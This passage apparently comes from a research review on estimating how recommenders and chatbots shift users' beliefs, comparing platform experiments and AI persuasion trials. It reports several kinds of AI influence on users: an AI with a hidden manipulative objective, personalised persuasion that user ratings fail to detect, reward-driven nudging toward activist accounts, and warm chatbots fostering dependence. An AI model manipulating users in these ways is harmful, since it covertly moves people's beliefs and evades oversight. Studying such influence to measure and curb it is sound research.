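The three versions behave identically in any single run, so they match every experiment on real users equally well. They give different path-specific values because of a programming choice that doesn't correspond to anything known about people.

If a simulator's groups of users match randomised groups of real people on several feeds over several months, that is evidence that the simulator can forecast average beliefs on a similar feed. Natural-shifts reward could use such forecasts. But the match doesn't support claims about how one person's beliefs would have differed between two feeds.

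The comparison also has to involve change over time, because a language model may reproduce people's survey answers on a given day without predicting how a feed would change them. If an experiment's results were in its training data, the model may be repeating them instead of predicting them. Much of the training text also comes from people who already used recommenders, so telling the model to play someone who has never used one may not remove the recommenders' influence.

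Simulated users are more useful for testing whether a training method can produce manipulation, as in Carroll's 2024 experiment. This requires simulated users whom the system can manipulate, but not an accurate forecast of what any real person would have believed without the system.

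## Holdout and deactivation experiments on social platforms

Experiments can estimate how a group of users would develop on average under a baseline, but they can't show how any one person would have turned out under both conditions. Researchers have used five main designs on social platforms.

| Design | What changes | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout | A platform withholds a recommender or feature from a random group for months or years | The accumulated effect of having that feature |
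| Paid deactivation | Users accept money to stay off the platform for some weeks | The effect of a break from the whole platform, including friends and news |
| Feed switch | Users move from the platform's ranking to a newest-first feed, or the other way | The effect of changing the ranking now |
| Reranking by browser extension | Software on the user's computer moves, removes or adds posts | The effect of one specified change in content |
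| Automated accounts | Programs replay a real user's history and then follow a fixed rule | The effect of recommendations on what appears on the screen |

Most of these experiments study people who already use the platform, so they measure the effect of stopping or changing the system now, not the effect of never having started it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used these feeds to run two experiments at once. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had previously used the chronological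 feed, and about half of them were assigned to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed, and about half of them were assigned to the chronological feed.

Some people didn't stick to their assigned feed, so it matters which effect the researchers report. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's opinion after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed and $Y(0)$ her opinion after seven weeks on the chronological one.

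- The *average effect* is the mean of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ over everyone in some population.
- The *assignment effect* is the difference between everyone assigned to one feed and everyone assigned to the other, whatever they actually used. Papers call it the intention-to-treat effect.
- The *complier effect* is the mean of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ among people who use whichever feed they are assigned.

Researchers can calculate the complier effect from the assignment effect:

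$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\text{assignment effect}}{p_1 - p_0},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of people who use the algorithmic feed when assigned to it, and $p_0$ is the share who use it when assigned to the other. This requires two assumptions: that assignment affects opinions only through the feed people use, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told whichever feed they get. In the X experiment, about 85% of people said they had complied. If that rate was the same in every group, the denominator is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and the complier effect is about 1.4 times the assignment effect. Gauthier and colleagues describe their two sets of estimates as very similar. Neither one is the average effect for all X users, because it leaves out people who would never join such a study.

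The results below compare people by assignment. (Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine.)

| Share of people who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

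Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

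Three times as many people took part in the second comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain its result. Gauthier and colleagues' P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely. Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

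Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. If they later switch it off, they still follow those accounts and keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed became 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had left it off. Similarly, users in the earlier example kept their taste for outrage after the platform stopped showing it to them.

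Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The results stayed much the same when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many people who switched it on had probably used it before, so the experiment didn't cleanly test first exposure.

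It is also unclear how much of the persistence is in people's minds and how much is in the list of accounts they follow. Carroll and colleagues' model puts that list in the world state and opinions in the user state. If someone cleared a user's list, her opinions might or might not return to where they had been. If designers treated opinions as delicate and the list as robust, the system could still earn reward by getting her to follow activists, as with the reader who subscribed to an angry newsletter.

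Earlier research had tried switching off the algorithm on other platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

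Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts may explain this result too. Guess and colleagues tested only a switch away from the algorithm, so their experiment does not show whether the algorithm had already changed people's attitudes. A chronological feed may also have effects that surveys of individuals do not detect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that such a feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, but that this effect appears only when the whole system is analyzed.

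### Reranking with a browser extension

A browser extension lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X and had them install an extension that could alter all three feeds. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

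One alternative moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and a second also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides.

Across all five combined, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or empathy for the other party.

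Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found a similar effect in a week. They studied 1,256 X users in the summer before the same election, and targeted posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Participants used their ordinary feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

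| Change in the feed | Exposure to the targeted posts | Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 91% lower | +2.1 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 23% higher | −2.5 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both effects are statistically significant, but the intervals nearly reach zero. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, which took place the day after the experiment ended and so can't show whether the change in warmth lasted.

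Six months of the milder changes had no larger effect than one week of moving hostile posts. The comparison is loose, because the rankings differed and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter what people saw on their phones, but it is a reason not to multiply short-term effects. If 2.1 points a week added up, 26 weeks would produce a change of 55 points. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a settled effect, since other research suggests that users take about three months to respond to a change in a platform.

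These experiments are decent evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, even though switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues compared the platforms' own rankings with rankings they hoped would improve people's attitudes, so the experiments measured the difference between two kinds of influence and don't estimate a natural trajectory.

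### Paying people to leave

Deactivation cuts users off from the friends, groups and news on a platform as well as its ranking. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of five extra weeks away among people who all took at least a week off.

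Some people in the deactivation group logged back in, but over the five weeks the share using the platform on a given day was still about 83% lower than in the control group. Allcott and colleagues report effects for compliers, the people who left because of the payment. These effects compare never using the platform with using it as much as the control group did. Given the 83% difference in use, an assignment effect of 0.083 would correspond to a complier effect of about 0.1.

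The clearest effect was on political participation, which fell by 0.17 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.09 for Instagram. This was mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions online less often, as expected when they are off the platform. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.10 standard deviations. They may have been better at spotting misinformation, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

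Effects on polarisation were small. For *issue polarisation* (how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy), the confidence intervals exclude any effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Affective polarisation fell by 0.03 on both platforms, which wasn't significant. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this narrowly missed the significance threshold Allcott and colleagues set in advance.

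An earlier experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and two co-authors, *The welfare effects of social media* (2020), found a larger effect. They randomised 2,897 people before the 2018 midterm elections, and leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, which wasn't significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the later effect was smaller because politics was harder to avoid in a presidential year, so leaving Facebook made less difference, or because the two surveys covered issues that responded differently.

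Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation cuts people off from accounts they already follow, while a chronological feed keeps those accounts. That could explain why leaving Facebook changed some political attitudes when switching off its algorithm did not. Neither experiment changes what users experienced before it began.

### Replaying a user's history with bots

It is hard to tell from a person's viewing record how much the recommender contributed and how much she would have looked for anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using bots that first copy a real user's history. One bot then keeps watching what the user watched, while the others follow a simple rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking a random video from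 the homepage.

The bots that relied only on recommendations saw more moderate content than the real user. In a related test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

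This design removes the user's choices and keeps the recommender, which is the reverse of a natural trajectory. It provides useful evidence against the idea that YouTube was leading partisan viewers further than they would go by themselves. But years of recommendations may have already produced those viewers' preferences, and a bot that copies their history starts from that point. Sidebar recommendations can also stop reflecting a partisan history much faster than a person changes her mind.

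Audits of other platforms have a similar limit, since they use automated accounts, which have no beliefs for the content to affect. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm increased right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. This agrees with what Gauthier and colleagues found about content in 2023.

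### What a deactivated user represents

Someone who has been off Facebook for five weeks still has the beliefs, friends and habits she acquired while using it. The break itself can also have a lasting effect. After the payments in the 2020 experiment stopped, people in the deactivation group spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group, and their use was still lower at the end of December.

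People also replace a platform with other media. Allcott and colleagues tracked app use for participants who allowed it. Without Facebook, people spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced about 26% of the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent in the Facebook app. Without Instagram, people replaced about 57% of the control group's 16 minutes a day, nearly all of it with other social apps. The Instagram experiment therefore comes closer to comparing two mixtures of social media than to comparing social media with none. As with the two rival assistants, this can hide influence that the platforms share.

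The people in these experiments are unusual. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the study; 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 52,821 agreed to take part and deactivate. The final sample was about one in 530 of those invited, and its members were more liberal and more interested in politics than other users. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to correct for characteristics such as party, race and education, but they couldn't correct for willingness to give up Facebook for $150. People who depend heavily on Facebook probably refused more often, and they may be the ones it has influenced most.

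The surveys also don't collect the ratings that natural-shifts reward needs. They ask, for instance, how warmly a user feels towards Republicans or whether she approves of an investigation. She may change her mind about Zelensky because she has read new claims about him, but still want the same things from her government and her feed. She may also develop a taste for angry posts without changing any of her answers. Followed accounts and time spent reflect her tastes in content more closely, but inferring preferences from them still requires a choice model.

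Some states may also change too slowly for an experiment of a few weeks to detect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this is one reason opinions on current issues changed in the X experiment but partisanship did not.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose we could measure the average opinion of three groups at the same date. Let $A$ be the average for people who kept using a platform, $B$ the average for people who stopped a few weeks ago, and $N$ the average if the same people had never used it. The platform's accumulated influence is

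$$A - N = (A - B) + (B - N).$$

A deactivation experiment estimates only $A - B$. If past influence lasts, $B - N$ can be large even when $A - B$ is close to zero. The observed trajectory matches the natural one on average only if $A - B$ and $B - N$ add up to zero, and the experiment cannot test this because it has no data on $N$.

How much we can learn from a null result therefore depends on how fast influence fades. Suppose years of Facebook use have raised issue polarisation by 0.3 standard deviations, and half of that increase would disappear within a year of leaving. After five weeks, only about 6% of it would have disappeared, so $A - B$ would be about 0.02. The 2020 experiment excludes only effects larger than 0.04, so its data are consistent with a difference this small. If the influence instead halved every five weeks, $A - B$ would be 0.15, and the experiment would almost certainly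 have detected it.

The null result is therefore good evidence against a large influence that fades quickly, but weak evidence against one that lasts. Allcott and colleagues similarly conclude that if Facebook contributes to polarisation, the effect is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

A null average effect can also hide changes in opposite directions. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarisation among strong Democrats and reduced it among strong Republicans, although the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups' views may have become more favourable to the Democrats. This would make Democrats look more polarised and Republicans less so, leaving the average almost unchanged.

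The conclusion also depends on which outcomes are measured. Gauthier and colleagues detected a political effect of X's algorithm in responses to questions about policy and current events, but not in partisanship or affective polarisation. A comparison with a natural trajectory would have to cover every part of the user state that the designers care about, and surveys usually cover a small part of that state.

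### What a platform would have to run

A long-running holdout comes closest to a usable baseline, because it can let differences build up and doesn't depend on people agreeing to leave. In one large holdout, Twitter staff and academic collaborators placed about 2 million randomly chosen users on a reverse-chronological feed, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). They found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. But they measured the reach of content, and estimating a natural trajectory would also require data on what the users came to believe and want.

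The platform would have to assign people when they join and keep the assignment for years, preferably with both a chronological and a random feed for comparison. It would also have to move some people between groups, as the X experiment did. After two years, for example, it could switch the recommender off for half of those who had it. Comparing that half later with people who never had it would measure $B - N$, the influence that remains after someone stops.

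The platform should survey people who have left, as well as surveying current users and asking them to rate items. If the chronological feed bores casual users and they close their accounts, those who remain will be more committed than the average user of the recommender, even if neither feed changed anyone. The X experiment had a mild version of this problem, since 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't.

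The groups would have to be large. To detect a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.03, about the size found by Stray and colleagues, this comes to 17,400 people per group. In their study, the final survey had only 22% as many responses as the first one. At that rate, the platform would have to start with about 78,000 people per group. Poor compliance would raise the number further, because an assignment effect that is only 0.7 times as large takes about twice as many people to detect. A platform can avoid most of this problem by changing the feed on its own servers.

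These numbers are small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The commercial cost could be a bigger obstacle, since people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Assigning everyone by default avoids a sample of volunteers but raises an ethical problem, because many people would object to a platform experimenting on them for years without asking. Asking first would again limit the sample to volunteers.

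Even this experiment wouldn't show what people would be like in a world without recommenders, because new users have often used other platforms and their friends may still see the algorithmic feed. The recommender will also change while the experiment runs, so after three years the platform would have measured the combined effect of every version it had used. It would still have to predict the effect of the next one.

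## Randomised experiments with conversational AI

Researchers can test a chatbot more directly than a platform's feed. They can recruit people, randomly assign each one a version of the system, and set its instructions. Deciding what the comparison group should do instead is harder. As the example of the car ban showed, how much influence an assistant appears to have depends on whether it is compared with a refusal, a rival assistant or a friend.

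### One conversation, several comparison groups

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

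The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Another group talked to an AI that had to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did.

| Comparison group | How much further the AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|
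| Neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o | 12.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Tournament performers | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 4.2 |

(The figure for the neutral chat adds the online workers' own effect, 4.7 points, to the AI's advantage over them.)

The AI's influence is nearly three times as large when measured against the neutral chat as when measured against the debaters. If nobody would otherwise have discussed the policy with a participant, the neutral chat is the better baseline. If a campaign would have sent a skilled human instead, the participant's views would have moved anyway, and the AI adds only the difference between its effect and the human's.

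The last row helps to explain the AI's advantage. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from how much information it could supply.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and canvassers raised them by 6.6%. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

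That ratio depends on the neutral chat having no effect on donations. Suppose the chat put people in a good mood and raised donations by 5 points compared with no conversation. The AI's effect would then be 26.3 points and the canvassers' 11.6, a ratio of about 2.3. The gap between them would still be 14.7 points, because that comparison doesn't use the neutral group.

### Static text and writing assistants

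Reading the same case in a short message would also produce some of a conversation's effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. In part of this research, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its message did, or 41% more. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Using the message as the baseline therefore leaves out most of the conversation's influence, even though the message came from the same AI.

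Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and the comparison group wrote without AI. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the side it favoured. They were also more likely to support that side in a survey afterwards.

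*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues, reports similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-written arguments did. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. If so, a safety test that replaces the assistant with a ready-written argument would miss this part of its influence.

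Comparing a biased assistant with no assistant measures the effect of its opinions together with the effect of any help with writing. Comparing it with an unbiased assistant would separate these effects, but it is unclear what an unbiased assistant would suggest. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer.

### Weeks of use

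*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT, so the trial had no group without a chatbot.

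On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent less time socialising. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. A starting-state baseline can't separate such causes from the chatbot's influence.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. This choice also complicates the comparison between text and voice. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the engaging voice made people talk longer, for 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 with text. Someone who talks for six minutes by text is therefore a heavier user than is typical for the text group, and may differ from someone who talks for six minutes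 by voice, even though participants were randomly assigned to text or voice.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They made five versions of the same model using a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that makes its replies warmer or colder. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

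The trial's finding about emotional health changes with the comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in emotional health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A month of emotional conversations, against a month of political ones | −0.06 |
| A month of emotional conversations, against one conversation | +0.01, not significant |
| A month of political conversations, against one conversation | +0.09 |

Compared with political conversations, emotional ones look slightly harmful. Compared with a single conversation, they made no detectable difference, and political conversations look beneficial. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to the AI about emotions may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. The comparisons with a single conversation are weaker evidence, because chance didn't decide which study a person joined. (The interval they print for the political benefit, 0.08 to 0.25,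 also doesn't fit an estimate of 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.)

The trial also found that people's desire for future AI companionship changed with use, like the reader's taste for outrage. By the end, this desire was 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who used the warmer versions than among those who used the colder ones. People who used the warmer versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later.

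Meanwhile, the warmer versions became less appealing. Users rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

These are differences between warm and cold models, but few people would otherwise be using a cold one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already on the warm side, at 0.28 on a scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). The trial therefore doesn't show how differently a warm model would affect someone compared with her usual assistant.

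### Can users tell that a system influenced them?

Asking users to rate an assistant is much cheaper than running a trial with a comparison group. Ratings could replace some trials if people rated an assistant differently when it had influenced them.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this with 240 US adults who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and ranked them again. The researchers hid the companies' names and chose companies that reasonable investors could rank in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

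The AI could personalise its advice in two ways. With *style-based personalisation*, it matched its manner to the participant's personality. With *context-based personalisation*, it connected the same facts about the companies to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. Each of the four combinations (neither, either one alone, or both) had 60 participants. The baseline for each form of personalisation was therefore an AI that argued for its ranking without that form.

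Style had no reliable effect on decisions. Context had a large one.

| Outcome | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liked it (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Felt that it influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

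Rahman and colleagues detected no change in any of the seven ratings of the AI, including response quality, intelligence, moral trust and willingness to return. In a check designed after collecting the data, they ruled out changes larger than 0.4 standard deviations for every rating except likeability. A company that monitored only these ratings would probably have missed an increase of 24 percentage points in the share of people who changed their decision.

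Participants who received context-based personalisation felt more influenced. Asking participants directly about influence can therefore reveal effects that quality ratings miss, at least when there is another group to compare with.

Participants' reports of feeling influenced are a less reliable guide to how much any one person changed. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (correlation 0.40), partly because they had more room to move. But starting distance correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with feeling influenced (0.12). To report the AI's influence accurately, a participant would have to know how she would have ranked the companies without it, which she can't observe either.

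The experiment also doesn't show how much the AI influenced people overall, because no group looked at the companies again without an AI. Among participants who received neither form of personalisation, 26.7% still changed their ranking, and some of them might have done so without the AI.

The effect on decisions was narrower than the rankings suggest. Participants, who had no money at stake, also rated how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings moved towards the AI's view by almost the same amount with or without context-based personalisation.

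In other trials, ratings did change along with influence, but not always in the same direction. The AI that raised more money than the canvassers also got better ratings than they did. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled and explained the AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the hidden objective than the other participants' beliefs did, and they rated the AI as less ethical and reliable.

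Less specific warnings may not be enough. In the 2026 writing experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift in their opinions. Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way. People also seem poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 persuasion trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

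### Minutes and months

Researchers have followed only a few of these effects beyond the end of the trial.

| Effect | Contact with the AI | Last measurement | Result then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion, 2026 | One or more short conversations | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points left of 12.9 |
| Charitable giving | One conversation, about 10 minutes | About 4.5 months later | No detectable effect |
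| Persuasion by GPT-4o, 2025 | One or more short conversations | One month later | 36% to 42% of the effect left |
| Wish for AI companionship | Four weeks | End of the trial | 5.8 points higher with warm models |
| Personalised stock advice | Up to 10 minutes | Straight afterwards | 24 percentage points more people changed their ranking |
| Opinionated writing assistants | One writing task | Survey after the task | Opinions closer to the AI's |

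For the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people responded. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

These results suggest that influence doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 42% remained after one month and the same proportion survived each month after that, less than 0.1% would remain after ten months, but the 2026 trials found about 14%. The two sets of trials used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. But if most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts, neither a survey on the same day nor one a month later is enough to predict its long-term size.

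How the lasting part builds up across conversations is also unknown. As with the reranked feeds, the effect of one conversation can't be multiplied by the number of conversations, because people might become harder to persuade or hear the same arguments again. Finding out would require assigning people different numbers of conversations and following them for months afterwards.

### What training could take from a trial

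The most direct use of trial results is to predict the average effect of a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive.

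If a developer reversed the procedure and sent the reply with the lowest predicted effect, the chatbot would probably learn to tell people less, because information is one of the main things that changes their minds. Path-specific objectives had the same problem in the signalling game.

A better use of the data is to estimate the baseline probabilities for natural-shifts reward from a control group that had a neutral chat, though this works only for one belief and at the dates when researchers survey the group. A trial with a human tutor as the comparison would provide the probabilities for a different baseline. An assistant that discusses thousands of subjects would need many such trials, or a model that generalises between them.

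Trials can also show when ratings from a single conversation are misleading. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models' lead in ratings was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Developers could train on later ratings instead, but those come from people whose wish for AI companionship may have changed during the month. New users could rate the twentieth-session conversations without having been influenced by a month of use, but they might not understand what the long-term users valued.

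A developer could also set a warning threshold and delay a release if a trial finds too large an effect. Kirk and colleagues looked for users who became more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less. They estimated one additional such user for every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. A developer would need about 1,500 people in each group for four weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and would have to repeat the trial for each substantially different version.

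Any threshold also depends on the comparison group. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that conversations with the model's voice mode shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans. GPT-4o would therefore have passed a rule that allowed any model less persuasive than a person, even if both had large effects compared with no conversation. The card reports that the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8% a week later, so the result could also depend on when the test measures opinions.

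Developers could also use trials to check simulated users. A good simulator should reproduce the AI's smaller effect when it writes at human speed and the sharp fall in its influence over ten months. It should also show people losing interest in a warm chatbot while wanting more AI companionship. A simulator that matches only people's opinions straight after a conversation could wrongly predict that every change is permanent. Matching the trial results would have the same limits here as for social feeds.

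None of these uses gives the counterfactual trajectory of one user, because each participant experiences only one of the conditions. In the 2026 persuasion trials, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 34% after talking to the most successful type of human persuader. Given these results, the chance that someone the AI converted would have stayed opposed after talking to the human could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. It is 29% (14/48) if the AI converts everyone the human would have converted, and 100% if the AI and the human convert entirely different people. Having the person talk to the human afterwards wouldn't narrow this range, because they would begin that conversation as a supporter.

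## When users influence one another

A holdout compares people who use a system with people who don't. The difference equals the system's effect only if each person's outcome doesn't depend on who else uses it. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues used the word in a different sense, for the agent that took sushi off the belt. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* describes it as a treatment "spilling over" to other people in a network. Someone held out of a new feed still talks to people who use it, reads what they post and is affected by norms they shape.

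### One person at 4, everyone else at 5

Suppose person $i$'s attitude shifts by

$$y_i = x_i + 0.8\,\bar{y},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if she uses the system and 0 if she doesn't, and $\bar{y}$ is the average shift in the population. If everyone uses it, then $\bar{y} = 1 + 0.8\bar{y}$, so the average shift is 5. One held-out person in a large population shifts by 0.8 × 5 = 4. The holdout therefore reports an effect of 1, although the system moved the population by 5.

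A bigger holdout wouldn't help. If only 60% of people use the system, the average shift is 3. Users shift by 3.4 and held-out people by 2.4, so the difference is still 1.

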